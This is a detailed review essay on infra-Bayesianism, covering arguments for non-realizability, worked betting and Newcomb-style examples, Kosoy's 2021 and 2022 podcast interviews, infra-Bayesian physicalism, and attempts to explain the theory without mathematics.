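Larsen argues that an agent that modelled every bit of its environment would have to model itself in every detail. Its self-model would be at least as big as the whole agent, which leads to an infinite regress. The argument goes back to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment. Gelb makes a similar claim, called "irreflexivity", that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. Gelb concludes that a self-modifying agent cannot have a perfect model of itself,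 and that if Omega (a powerful predictor) has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega.

A reader of Larsen's post replied that the argument, stated so informally, is "more naturally false than true", because of quines and compression. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Here is one in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

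Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with a copy of the whole instruction. It is a complete, finite description of itself with no infinite regress, because the quoted part describes the rest and the rest specifies what to do with the quoted part. The reader suggested that an agent could store a world in the same way, by leaving holes in its description wherever the description itself has to appear, compressing everything else, and putting the compressed data into the holes.

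Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved a result of this kind for whole universes. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which, roughly, lets a program use its own source code. Wolpert considers a universe whose evolution a computer could calculate and which can itself run any program. Such a universe can contain a computer that simulates all of it, including itself, and finishes simulating any given finite stretch of time in a finite time. These are strong conditions, and the computer's memory must be able to grow without limit. Wolpert does not assume that the actual universe meets them, but the theorem shows that the regress does not make exact self-modelling impossible in principle.

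The claim that an agent cannot fit inside its own head needs to be restated as a claim about resources, and one way to do this is to count states. Suppose the world has 100 bits and the agent occupies 40 of them. The other 60 bits can be in 2^60 states but the agent can be in only 2^40, so it cannot have a different internal state for each state of the rest of the world. The reader who brought up quines accepted this, but pointed out that an agent needs to encode only the likely worlds. If only 2^30 of the outside states are at all likely, 30 bits are enough.

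Another version of the argument is about time. Larsen notes that a program cannot call a slower program as a subroutine and still finish on time, so an agent's hypotheses have to run faster than the agent does. An agent with a second to decide cannot run a simulation that takes an hour. Kosoy made the same point to Filan by calling Bayesian agents dogmatic about the world's low computational complexity. Gelb's claim about Omega and Bob also holds up only as a claim about running time, since two programs can contain each other's source code, but neither will ever act if each tries to run the other to the end first.

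The argument also applies to agents that are not part of the world, as Larsen's other main example shows. A person playing Minecraft is outside the game and interacts with it only through a screen and a keyboard. The player can consider simple hypotheses, such as "every block is stone" or "each block is stone or wood with equal chances, independently of the rest", but the true distribution of states would take more data than a human brain can store. Even 100 blocks of stone or wood can be arranged in about 10^30 ways.

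The Minecraft example is good, but Larsen misidentifies the difficulty. A fixed program generates each new Minecraft world from a single number, its seed. A player could write down the short, true hypothesis that this program generated the world from some seed. The difficulty is that the player can't mentally run the program for every possible seed while deciding where to dig.

A reader asked Gelb whether an agent has to run its hypotheses at all, and gave an example from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. A learner has to identify a hidden function that assigns a number to every graph. It knows that the function gives either the size of the largest clique, a group of points in which every two are joined, or the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two are joined. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either function for large graphs,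 but a learner that can choose which graph to ask about needs only one question. It can, for example, draw five points, join every pair and ask for the number, which is 5 if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, not on the complexity of each hypothesis in it.

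Kosoy replied that this was true but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Kosoy also thought it "extremely implausible" that anyone could find a class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. People build learning agents because they don't know most of what the agent needs to know, or can't be bothered to write it down, so the class has to be very broad, which makes it hard to learn.

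This is a good reply, but it replaces the word "impossible" with a judgement about plausibility. Kosoy could have added that an agent needs to do more than identify the right hypothesis. The learner in the example now knows that the function measures cliques. If someone shows it a tangled graph of a thousand points and offers a bet on the function's value, it still cannot price the bet, although the true hypothesis has been in its prior from the start.

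A theorem in a short LessWrong post, *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, makes this limit more precise. It concerns a stream of bits that look random to anyone who lacks the time to compute them. Computing the nth bit takes 2^n steps multiplied by the number of times that 2 divides n. A predictor with 2^n steps for the nth bit must guess at bits 4, 12, 20 and so on, because 2 divides each of those numbers twice. A predictor with 2 × 2^n steps gets all of those bits right. After ten of them, it is 1,024 times likelier than the first predictor to have been right throughout, and the ratio grows without limit. But it must guess at bits 8, 24, 40 and so on, where a predictor with 3 × 2^n steps would overtake it. All of these predictors belong to the same complexity class, since their running times differ only by a constant factor, so no member of the class can keep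 up with all the others. The proof assumes that there is no shortcut for computing the bits. It does not involve self-reference or require the predictor to be part of what it predicts.

The claim that holds up is that an agent with limited time, whose designers know little about the world in advance, should not expect any hypothesis it can use to be exactly true of a world full of things as complicated as itself. Self-reference makes the problem worse, especially when other agents are trying to predict this one, but the case for non-realizability doesn't depend on it. Gelb lists the complexity of the real world as a reason separate from self-reference. It would also have been the better reason for Larsen to put first.

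### Hypotheses that leave something open

Even if no complete description will be true, an agent can still hold incomplete descriptions that are true. Larsen illustrates this by returning to the two-bit world, where the agent knows that the first bit is 1 but knows nothing about the second. As with the urn, the agent can keep every distribution that fits what it knows, which here means every distribution in which the first bit is certainly 1. The probability of D can then be anything from 0 to 1.

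Larsen swaps the bits halfway through, describing complete uncertainty over the first bit, which the agent knows, and then the set of distributions in which the second bit is 1. Under this set, a bet that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 has a worst-case value of 0, even though the bet should be certain to pay. The mistake could confuse a reader new to sets of distributions for some time.

Larsen's longer example is an infinite sequence of bits with the hypothesis "all odd-numbered bits are 0". The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make the odd bits 0, whatever the even bits are. The set is convex because any mixture of these distributions also makes the odd bits 0. A bet that pays 1 if bit 3 is 0 is certain to pay 1, while a bet on bit 2 has a worst case of 0, whether it is a bet on 0 or on 1. The hypothesis would be true even if no computer could reproduce the process that generates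 the even bits. Of the short examples in the two introductions, this one best shows how an agent can believe something true about a world too complex for it to model fully.

Larsen describes the set correctly in words, but the formula for it is wrong. The formula requires that any sequence with probability above zero have 0 in every odd position. When a fair coin determines every bit, each individual infinite sequence has probability zero, so the coin meets this requirement even though half its odd bits are 1. The formula should instead require that the event "all odd bits are 0" have probability 1.

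### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

Gelb's main argument against Bayesianism is a story about betting. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and each yes with probability 1/2. Omega chooses which question to ask a player, who can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and what the player will do.

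Bob is a Bayesian who thinks his bet has no influence on the answer. Whichever question comes up, he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he bets. Suppose he would bet yes on both questions. He would be right about both only 1/4 of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one he gets wrong, so his real expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set instead of Bob's single distribution. Every distribution in the set gives the four combinations of answers equal probability, but the distributions differ in how Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. Every way of betting has a negative expected result under at least one of them. Declining is worth 0 under all of them, so Ingrid declines.

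Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair beforehand but guarantee a loss. That is a little too strong for a single round, because Bob wins $1.10 whenever both answers are yes, whichever question Omega asks. He loses only on average over the possible answers. But over 100 rounds with new questions, he can expect to lose $47.50, and his chance of finishing ahead is less than one in 100,000. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2022) uses a broader definition, under which a Bayesian with a misspecified model is Dutch-booked if it accepts every bet and, under each possible state of the world, its payoff is negative either in every outcome or in expectation.

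Thinking about why Omega is asking this question helps Bob surprisingly little. Suppose he works out that when Omega asks A, the answer is yes only a third of the time. Then he should bet on no, which he now values at 2/3 × 1.1 − 1/3 × 1 = 0.40, and Omega will have predicted that too. Bob will always consider one of the two answers at least 50% likely, so he will always value one of the bets at 0.05 or more. As long as his probabilities don't depend on his own bet, he can never justify declining. Gelb concludes that Bob must either give up the causality assumption, and believe in an odd causal structure, or go on losing.

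The alternative is less odd than Gelb makes it sound, because Bob only has to believe that Omega's choice of question depends on his policy, which is true. He doesn't have to believe that betting on yes turns the answer into no. If he compares whole policies before Omega asks anything, betting on both questions is worth −0.475 however he answers them. Betting on just one is worth −0.50, since Omega will ask it exactly when his answer is wrong. Declining is worth 0, so Bob declines, using only a single prior. The reader of Larsen's post who wanted to keep Bayesian beliefs and adopt a better decision theory was right that this works in this example.

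But this Bob needs a correct model of how Omega chooses, and the case for non-realizability applies to Omega too. If Omega uses one fixed method, Bob can learn it. Suppose he starts out 99% sure that Omega picks questions at random and 1% sure that it picks against him. After a typical 20 rounds, with 5 wins and 15 losses, he has lost $9.50, gives 12% to the second hypothesis, and stops betting. But Omega could instead play fair for a thousand rounds and then start cheating, or cheat only when the stakes are high. Bob would need a hypothesis for every such scheme, while Ingrid's set already covers them all.

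If Omega chooses by tossing a coin, betting is worth 5 cents a round, and Ingrid misses out on that every time. If she also gave some weight to the hypothesis that Omega chooses at random, she would bet once that weight exceeded about 90%. Bob would start betting at exactly the same weight if he compared whole policies and divided his belief between a random Omega and one that picks against him.

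Either of them could do better by tossing a coin to decide between yes and no. If Omega can't foresee the toss, half the bets are correct no matter which question it asks, and the player gains 5 cents a round on average. The Bob who thinks his bet makes no difference has no reason to toss the coin, because he values it and a plain yes equally, at 0.05. Ingrid values the coin at 0.05 and a plain yes at −0.475. She should decline only if Omega can predict the coin too.

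## What do the podcast interviews with Vanessa Kosoy convey?

In March 2021, Kosoy explained infra-Bayesianism to Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about research on the dangers of advanced AI. Filan offered the interview as context for the technical posts, not a replacement for them. That description is fair, but the interview is clearer than the posts on a few points, usually because Filan asked about something the posts left implicit.

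### A dogmatic belief in a simple world

Early on, Filan summarizes the theory as a way to handle both a world outside the agent's hypotheses and predictors. Kosoy replies that the second is a special case of the first, because an agent cannot have an exact model of whatever is predicting it. This explains why Kosoy can spend the opening minutes on Newcomb's problem before mentioning sets of distributions.

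When Filan asks why ordinary probability theory isn't enough, Kosoy answers that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An agent with limited computing power can work only with probability distributions it can compute, and averaging several of them according to a prior gives another distribution it can compute. So the agent assigns probability 1 to the claim that a process it can compute generates the world, and no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Kosoy says Bayesians know they shouldn't be certain of something false, but can't avoid it in this case.

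The remark is about the process that produces the bits, not the bits themselves. An agent that treats a sequence of bits as tosses of a fair coin is certain that no program could print the whole infinite sequence, because there are only countably many programs and each program's output has probability zero under fair coin tosses. The agent rules out hidden order that it cannot compute, such as the order in a sequence that records which programs eventually halt.

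Kosoy shows how a hypothesis can avoid the dogma with the example of an infinite sequence in which half the bits are 0 and the others can be anything. Larsen later borrowed or reinvented this example. Kosoy starts with the even bits at 0 but then describes a set in which the odd bits are 0. One listener quoted that sentence as the point where they gave up on the explanation. Another, a humanities graduate, paused the recording after 28 minutes to look up "convex" and found only explanations that required linear algebra. Filan replied that nobody needs the word to follow the episode, and that perhaps it would have been better to say so on air.

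### Why not average the set?

Filan's best question is why the agent shouldn't average over its set and remain a Bayesian. In 2021, Kosoy replied that any average makes definite predictions about the bits the agent knows nothing about. Filan asked again in a second interview in April 2022, and Kosoy added that bad predictions about the unknown bits can stop the agent from learning about the regular ones.

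Kosoy gave no figures, but a small example shows the effect. Suppose that every even bit is 0 and that a third of the odd bits are 1, in an order the agent cannot compute. A Bayesian agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. "Zeros" makes every even bit 0 and gives each odd bit a 0.9 chance of being 1. "Coins" makes every bit a fair toss. After 60 bits, of which 10 are 1, the series has a probability of 0.9^10 × 0.1^20 under "zeros" and 0.5^60 under "coins", which is about 249 times as much. Although the agent has seen 30 zeros in a row in the even positions, it gives a probability of only 0.502 that the next even bit is 0. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "every even bit is 0, and the odd bits can be anything" makes no prediction about the odd bits, so they cannot count against it.

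Kosoy did not mention that the failure requires hypotheses that link the odd bits to the even bits. In Filan's example, the agent treats the odd bits as fair tosses whatever it believes about the even ones. The odd bits reduce the likelihood of every hypothesis by the same factor, so the agent learns the even bits without trouble.

Listeners had already argued about this in the online discussion of the 2021 interview, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One thought that Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, would surely learn that the even bits are 0, but conceded after considering what the programs would look like. Each program has to store the odd bits seen so far as a list. A program that prints 0 in the even positions forever is hardly shorter than one that stops doing so when the list runs out, because the end of the list already marks where to switch. A preference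 for simplicity can therefore tie the odd bits to the even ones. This shows how the problem can arise, but not that it must, and another participant still thought that Solomonoff induction could probably handle this pattern, though not more general ones.

### Where the prior goes

Filan asks whether the agent is "basically just a Bayesian over these hypotheses", with worst-case reasoning only within each one, and Kosoy more or less agrees. In 2020, Diffractor and Kosoy had left this point to a preview and a comment, so it was harder to find for readers of the introduction than for Filan's listeners.

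Kosoy also describes an equivalent method, which merges the hypotheses into a single set. This set contains every average, weighted by the prior, that can be formed by picking one distribution from each hypothesis's set. The two methods agree because Murphy's pick from one set doesn't restrict the pick from another, so choosing the worst distribution from each set gives the worst average.

Kosoy adds that if the real world lies in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. This claim is too strong without a further condition. Kosoy mentions only near the end of the interview that guarantees for learning agents usually assume an environment in which no mistake is irreversible. Filan never asks how the learning works, and admitted in the online discussion to not having understood that part of the theory and being "too afraid to ask".

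The worst-case rule gets even less explanation. Kosoy first mentions it in the middle of an answer about updating and later compares it to risk aversion. The better reason came in 2022: if the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent is guaranteed at least its worst-case expected utility. The lack of this reason hurt the 2021 discussion, where someone asked for an explanation fit for a five-year-old and was told that an evil deity called Murphy had picked the worst possible world before you were conceived. That explanation is misleading, because an agent that believed it would have no use for a prior.

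### Updating and predictors in the 2021 interview

Kosoy explains well why updating needs off-history value, meaning the value in branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. The best plan may accept a little less in one branch to avoid doing too badly in another, and an agent that forgets the other branch stops hedging in this way.

Kosoy then calls counterfactual mugging "exactly the perfect example", but it isn't one. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, a Bayesian with a single distribution is also tempted not to pay, and only the point about hedging is specific to sets of distributions.

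Filan half-jokingly asked whether a person who converts to infra-Bayesianism at 40 should start the worst-case calculation at conversion or at birth. Kosoy hadn't thought about it, but answered that it should start at birth, with the earlier foolishness treated as a constraint. This is because an infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if the observed event had not happened, neither of which Bayes' rule uses.

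Kosoy first claims that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" involving predictors, then immediately narrows this to a very large class of them. Pseudocausality, the condition that sets the exact limit, comes up when Filan mentions the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Kosoy describes it as a fairness condition on environments and suggests that an agent might get around it by occasionally acting at random.

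Filan objects that this shouldn't help. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large one empty, and nothing the agent does in front of an empty box can prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy's first reply doesn't resolve the objection, but a more careful description of the model does. Omega predicts only what the agent intends to do on seeing a full box. A biased coin flip then determines whether the intended action is reversed, and Omega fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the result.

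Suppose the chance of a reversal is 1%, the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the small box holds $1,000. The agent intends to take only the large box, but Omega predicts that it intends to take both. In 1% of cases the coin reverses this prediction to "large box only", so Omega fills the box. The coin also reverses the agent's intention, so the agent takes both boxes and the prediction turns out to be false. With the Nirvana trick, even a 1% chance of being proved false keeps Murphy from choosing the false prediction. An agent that intends to take only the large box therefore expects about $990,000, and one that intends to take both expects about $11,000. Kosoy found the remedy "a little hacky" and wasn't sure that it had any deep justification.

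### Rohin Shah's summary

Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of alignment research for the Alignment Newsletter, said the 2021 interview finally made the sequence clear enough for him to summarize. He posted a draft summary under the original introduction, and Kosoy and Appel replied.

The draft explains updating best. Suppose an agent is considering two distributions, A and B, and observes something that had a probability of 50% under A and only 1% under B. Scaling each distribution by that probability leaves A with a total of 0.5 and B with 0.01. If the agent's plan will earn 1 from here under either distribution, the worst case is now B, at 0.01, so the agent would plan around the distribution that the evidence counts against. The solution is to add what the plan would have earned had the observation been different, weighted by the probability of that happening. If the plan would also have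 earned 1 then, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 and B is worth 0.01 + 0.99, so B is no longer worse than A. Kosoy made the same point on air in a single sentence that few listeners can have absorbed.

Shah is less accurate about the order of Knightian uncertainty and probability. The draft puts Knightian uncertainty at the top level and ordinary probabilities below it, but the theory's prior over hypotheses reverses that order, and the order can matter. Suppose the even bits are equally likely to be all 0 or all 1, nothing is known about the odd bits, and a bet pays 1 if the first odd bit matches the even ones. In Shah's arrangement, Murphy fixes the odd bit before the even bits are chosen at random, so the bet is worth 1/2. In Kosoy's, "even bits all 0" and "even bits all 1" are separate hypotheses, and Murphy can choose a mismatched odd bit in each, so the bet is worth 0. Shah's arrangement is a legitimate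 infradistribution, but a reader would take it for the structure of the whole theory and conclude that worst-case reasoning comes first.

Kosoy also pointed out that the environment may be too complex to model even when it doesn't contain the agent, and that decision theorists had used Knightian uncertainty long before. Shah accepted both corrections. The draft also reports success on "a variety of challenging decision problems" but doesn't mention the limit that Filan had drawn out.

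Shah also asked whether Knightian uncertainty would stop an agent from ever betting on the odd bits, even if it suspected that they leaned towards 1. Appel replied that the agent can hold a more informative hypothesis alongside the ignorant one, bet occasionally, and stop if it keeps losing.

An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose the agent can bet a dollar at even odds on each of 1,000 odd-numbered bits being 1. Under "lean", each of these bits has at least a 60% chance of being 1 whatever came before, so each bet gains at least 20 cents on average. Under "anything", Murphy can make every bet lose. A single bet is worthwhile only if the agent gives "lean" a probability above 5/6. But the agent can plan to keep betting unless it falls $20 behind. That plan is worth almost $200 under "lean" and −$20 under "anything", so it beats not betting if "lean" has a probability above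 about 9%.

### How Kosoy restated the basics in 2022

The second interview opens with a shorter, tidier account. Kosoy now uses the term "credal set", describes the imagined adversary straight away, and gives more credit to earlier work. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent update rule, expressed as orderings of policies. Kosoy and Appel contributed the a-measure formulation, the link to reinforcement learning and regret, and the treatment of predictors.

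The notation had also changed from utilities to losses. Kosoy mentions this only in passing, as a matter of convenience, so someone who goes straight from one recording to the other could easily miss it.

### What physicalism adds

Most of the second interview is about Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. In the usual models, an agent exchanges actions and observations with an environment separate from it, so each hypothesis has to predict what the agent will observe. The laws of physics only describe particles and fields. To predict observations, a hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that translate these into, say, the pixels of a camera, and those rules are complicated even if the physics is simple.

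Kosoy illustrates the harm with a towel thrown over the camera. For an agent that thinks in pixels, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it occurs is only slightly more complex than the hypothesis that they don't. A physicist would dismiss the first hypothesis because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. The two are connected. For example, the number on a computer's screen depends on the output of the program it is running. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for itself by checking whether the universe is running that code, and on what inputs. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that its program, given a red room as input, raises the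 left hand, and then that it raises the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

This test is meaningful only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about a computation's output. As Kosoy told a reader of the post, the universe is always running 2 + 2, because nobody can seriously suppose a different answer and look for the effects.

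Listeners need the written version to learn what has been proved about whether the universe is running a given program. Suppose that a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", or 0.5 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove only that the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.5, so it may be running for certain. On air, Kosoy instead says that the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running the program.

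This one-sidedness comes from the bridge transform, the operation that turns a physicalist hypothesis into a belief about which programs are running. Its definition considers every way of swapping programs' assumed outputs for others. After each swap, one discards the cases that contradict what the physical world reveals, and the original hypothesis must still allow whatever remains. In the example, any probability assigned to "the lamp reveals nothing about the program" has to fit under both distributions, so their overlap limits it. Kosoy explains the purpose of the transform very well in speech, but nobody could reconstruct the condition from the recording. The transcript has bracketed notes explaining the Greek letters, which listeners did not have.

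The oddest consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. A finer description of the universe could always reveal more programs running, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. If the agent wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program runs, whatever the agent did.

Suppose the agent cares only about being in a green room, with a loss of 0.1, or a red room, with a loss of 0.9. A universe in which it experiences neither must have a loss of at least 0.9, and a universe in which it experiences both must have a loss of at most 0.1. Adding the experience of the red room never increases the loss, however unpleasant the room is. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome.

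Kosoy calls the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework and tells Filan only that there are various speculations about it. The post lists them: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, people who prefer death to suffering may not really believe that death is the end, or we may have to accept the consequence. Marcus Ogren, who considers the requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier version, removes it with new definitions in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), so the 2022 interview is out of date on this point.

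Filan also asks what loss bounds the theory provides, and Kosoy answers that the post proves none. The towel and red room examples show why someone might want such a theory, but they are not evidence that a physicalist agent would learn well. Kosoy's later *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, recorded for research scholars in the winter of 2024, do not cover physicalism.

### The interviews and Shah's draft against the six tests

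| Test | 2021 interview | 2022 interview | Shah's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why one prior fails | Yes, through the dogmatic belief | Yes, and more fully | Partly, through self-modelling only |
| Worst case only within each hypothesis | Yes, once Filan asks | Not in the restated basics | No, the order is reversed |
| What is guaranteed | Partly | Yes for the floor, but regret only by name | Only in Kosoy's reply |
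| Why updating needs off-history value | Yes | Barely | Yes, and best of the three |
| When the treatment of predictors fails | Yes | No | No |
| Credal sets distinct from infradistributions | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it never names the special case |

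## Can infra-Bayesianism be explained without mathematics?

By 2022, people close to the theory had noticed that most people who started reading about it gave up. In March, *Job Offering* (Demski, Kosoy and Appel, 2022) advertised for someone to help communicate it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote the advertisement. Several people had told Demski that they "bounced off" the existing posts, and Demski had worked carefully through the first three without becoming fluent enough to use them.

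Applicants for the job had to be able to understand all of the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis and measure theory, and be good editors. They would not be removing the mathematics, but would probably rewrite the theory from the ground up and help with a textbook and an exercise sheet. The next day Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with a forum of category theorists, who might also spot flaws in the theory's abstractions.

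Readers who commented on Demski's advertisement mostly wanted something lighter. One offered to test an article for lay readers. Another had searched and read for a while but still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was, and guessed that the point was "to put some bayes in your bayes". One commenter thought a few hundred hours of such work might need bounties of $50,000 to $100,000, and another said they would probably not take on such a long project for the chance of winning a prize. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and any output, and the reply was "Yes", with no details.

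### Wentworth's prize

A year later, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize anyway: $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory (*$500 Bounty/Contest*, 2023). Wentworth guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian playing a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. On this view, Kosoy and Appel had rederived a lot of game theory in needlessly abstract language. An entry could also win by explaining where the guess was wrong.

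Four readers added $200, $500, $200 and $80, which brought the pool to $1,480. Someone who had looked closely at the theory then told one of them that it might not be very insightful. This reader kept the pledge but now expected the theory to amount to game theory. Another commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works, and that Kosoy had a result somewhere about the equivalence.

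No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. In May 2023 Wentworth gave 75% of the money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation so far and the only introduction whose concepts and language differed much from those of the original posts. It did not connect its explanation to the mathematics, which Wentworth thought was a reasonable omission. Wentworth reported having gained a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and how, but did not write it down. The award is therefore weak evidence that the essay works, since readers can feel that they understand a theory and still have it wrong.

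### A malevolent deity with limited powers

Matolcsi had studied infra-Bayesianism as one of Kosoy's mentees in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established researchers. By the time of the essay, Matolcsi had published a mostly critical review of the theory, and writes about it in the essay with limited enthusiasm.

Unlike most introductions, which begin with belief, Matolcsi's begins with learning. A learner has a class of hypotheses, and it learns the class if its policy has low expected regret under every hypothesis in it. But this doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well in environments outside the class.

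To show this, Matolcsi has an agent guess the digits of a sequence one at a time. Its hypotheses are all finite-state machines, processes with fixed memory and possibly some randomness. The real sequence has a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1110111001.

We can modify any policy that learns the class so that, whenever the digits so far match the square-free pattern, it guesses the opposite of the pattern's next digit. A finite-state machine is very unlikely to match the pattern for long, so this change causes almost no loss in expected performance under any of the agent's hypotheses. But on the real sequence, the agent guesses wrong every time. It sees a 0 in every fourth position for millions of digits and still guesses 1 there.

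Matolcsi admits that a real learner has no clear reason to contain such an instruction. The example proves that a guarantee is missing, but it is little evidence of how often learners fail. It still usefully adds to the arguments of Gelb and Larsen, because it applies to any learner with low regret on its class, Bayesian or not.

The explanation then introduces Murphy, "a malevolent deity" who can read the agent's mind and wants it to suffer the greatest possible loss over its lifetime. A law limits what Murphy can do, but the agent doesn't know which law, so its hypotheses are about Murphy's limits. A law might require every fourth digit to be 0, or it might let Murphy pick the probability of a 1 on every seventh digit from some range, with the rest left to chance.

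The agent learns these limits by noticing what goes well. If it keeps guessing 0 on the fourth digits and keeps being right, Murphy, who wants it to be wrong, probably has no choice. The agent can't be certain, since Murphy may be letting it win now to mislead it later, so it has to be ready to drop the law when its guesses start to fail.

This picture leads to a guarantee. Suppose the agent has low regret under the law "every fourth digit is 0, and Murphy chooses the others". Someone who knew this law would guess 0 on every fourth digit and, against Murphy, get a quarter of all digits right. So the agent must get at least about a quarter right in the long run on any sequence that obeys the law. If it did much worse on one of these sequences, Murphy could choose that sequence, and the agent's regret would not be low. The square-free sequence obeys the law, so the agent can no longer fail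 on it completely.

The guarantee does not determine which digits the agent will get right. On the square-free sequence, the agent could guess 1 everywhere, miss every fourth digit, and still be right about 61% of the time. Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this and would have liked a proof that the agent learns to predict every fourth digit. Kosoy objected in the comments that an agent shouldn't always guess those digits correctly, because a wrong guess might make other digits easier to predict. If one deliberate mistake in every four made the other three digits predictable, the agent would get three quarters right. Kosoy is right about agents in general, although in this example the guesses have no effect on the digits.

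Matolcsi requires low regret under every law instead of giving the laws weights. This serves the same purpose, because the worst case is still taken separately within each law. For a patient agent, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. If a law has a weight of 0.01 and the weighted average of the agent's regrets is 0.0001, then the agent's regret under that law is at most 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as the average does.

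The essay also uses learning to address Newcomb's problem, though Matolcsi is less confident about this part. A predictor fills a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Under one of the agent's laws, if the agent takes only that box and Murphy has left it empty, all the agent's losses vanish forever. Murphy would hate that, so under this law the box is full. The agent experiments by taking one box now and then. In ordinary life it finds no connection between its choice and the contents, so it goes back to taking everything. Against a predictor it finds the box full each time, which this law explains.

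A commenter asked why wiping out all losses is less contrived than the infinite reward of the original Nirvana trick. One answer is that having no losses is the best an agent can do but still has finite value, so a 1% chance of it is worth only 1% as much as a certainty of it. Matolcsi doesn't suggest that the method has limits, so a reader would not learn about pseudocausality here.

### The theory as a game against Murphy

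Matolcsi hardly uses game-theory vocabulary, but the digit-guessing agent fits Wentworth's proposal well. Suppose the agent guesses a single digit in a fourth position and scores 1 if it is correct. It gives probability 0.3 to the law that Murphy must show 0 there, and 0.7 to the hypothesis that Murphy may show either digit.

| Agent's plan | Murphy is free and shows 0 | Murphy is free and shows 1 | Murphy must show 0 | Value of the plan |
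|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Guess 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| Toss a coin that Murphy can't foresee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

In game theory terms, chance first picks one of two games, using the probabilities in the prior. Only Murphy sees which one. The agent commits to a plan, and Murphy replies with the worst result possible in that game. If the agent can't toss a coin, it guesses 0. Either guess loses when Murphy can choose freely, so only the game in which Murphy must show 0 affects the choice.

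Wentworth also saw a simple reason why the theory uses convex sets. If Murphy can choose either of two environments, Murphy can also choose between them at random, which gives every weighted average of the two. Matolcsi explains convexity from the agent's side. As with the gaps in the urn's range, adding the averages to the set doesn't change any worst case. Both explanations are correct, and neither needs geometry. A reading group still complained that Matolcsi's essay didn't try to explain convexity, and Matolcsi replied by quoting the paragraph that explains it.

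The explanation without mathematics becomes unclear at the coin in the last row of the table. Matolcsi writes that the agent at first guesses at random and sometimes succeeds, which "wouldn't happen if Murphy was totally unconstrained". But even an unconstrained Murphy can't stop the agent from being right half the time if he can't foresee the coin. The most recent commenter asked whether Murphy is supposed to know how the agent generates its random numbers, and what would justify this.

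Zero-sum game theory usually lets players randomise in secret, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem it then makes no difference who moves first. In the table, the agent can secure 0.5 when it moves first, and Murphy can hold it to 0.5 when Murphy moves first, by tossing a suitably biased secret coin. Without coins, the order matters. The agent gets 0.3 if it has to commit first. If a free Murphy has to commit first, Murphy shows 1, and the agent, which knows this but not which game it is in, guesses 1 and gets 0.7. Infra-Bayesian models usually let Murphy pick each observation after the agent has acted, so tossing a coin doesn't help the agent. It can benefit from the toss only if it has a hypothesis under which the digits can't depend on the toss.

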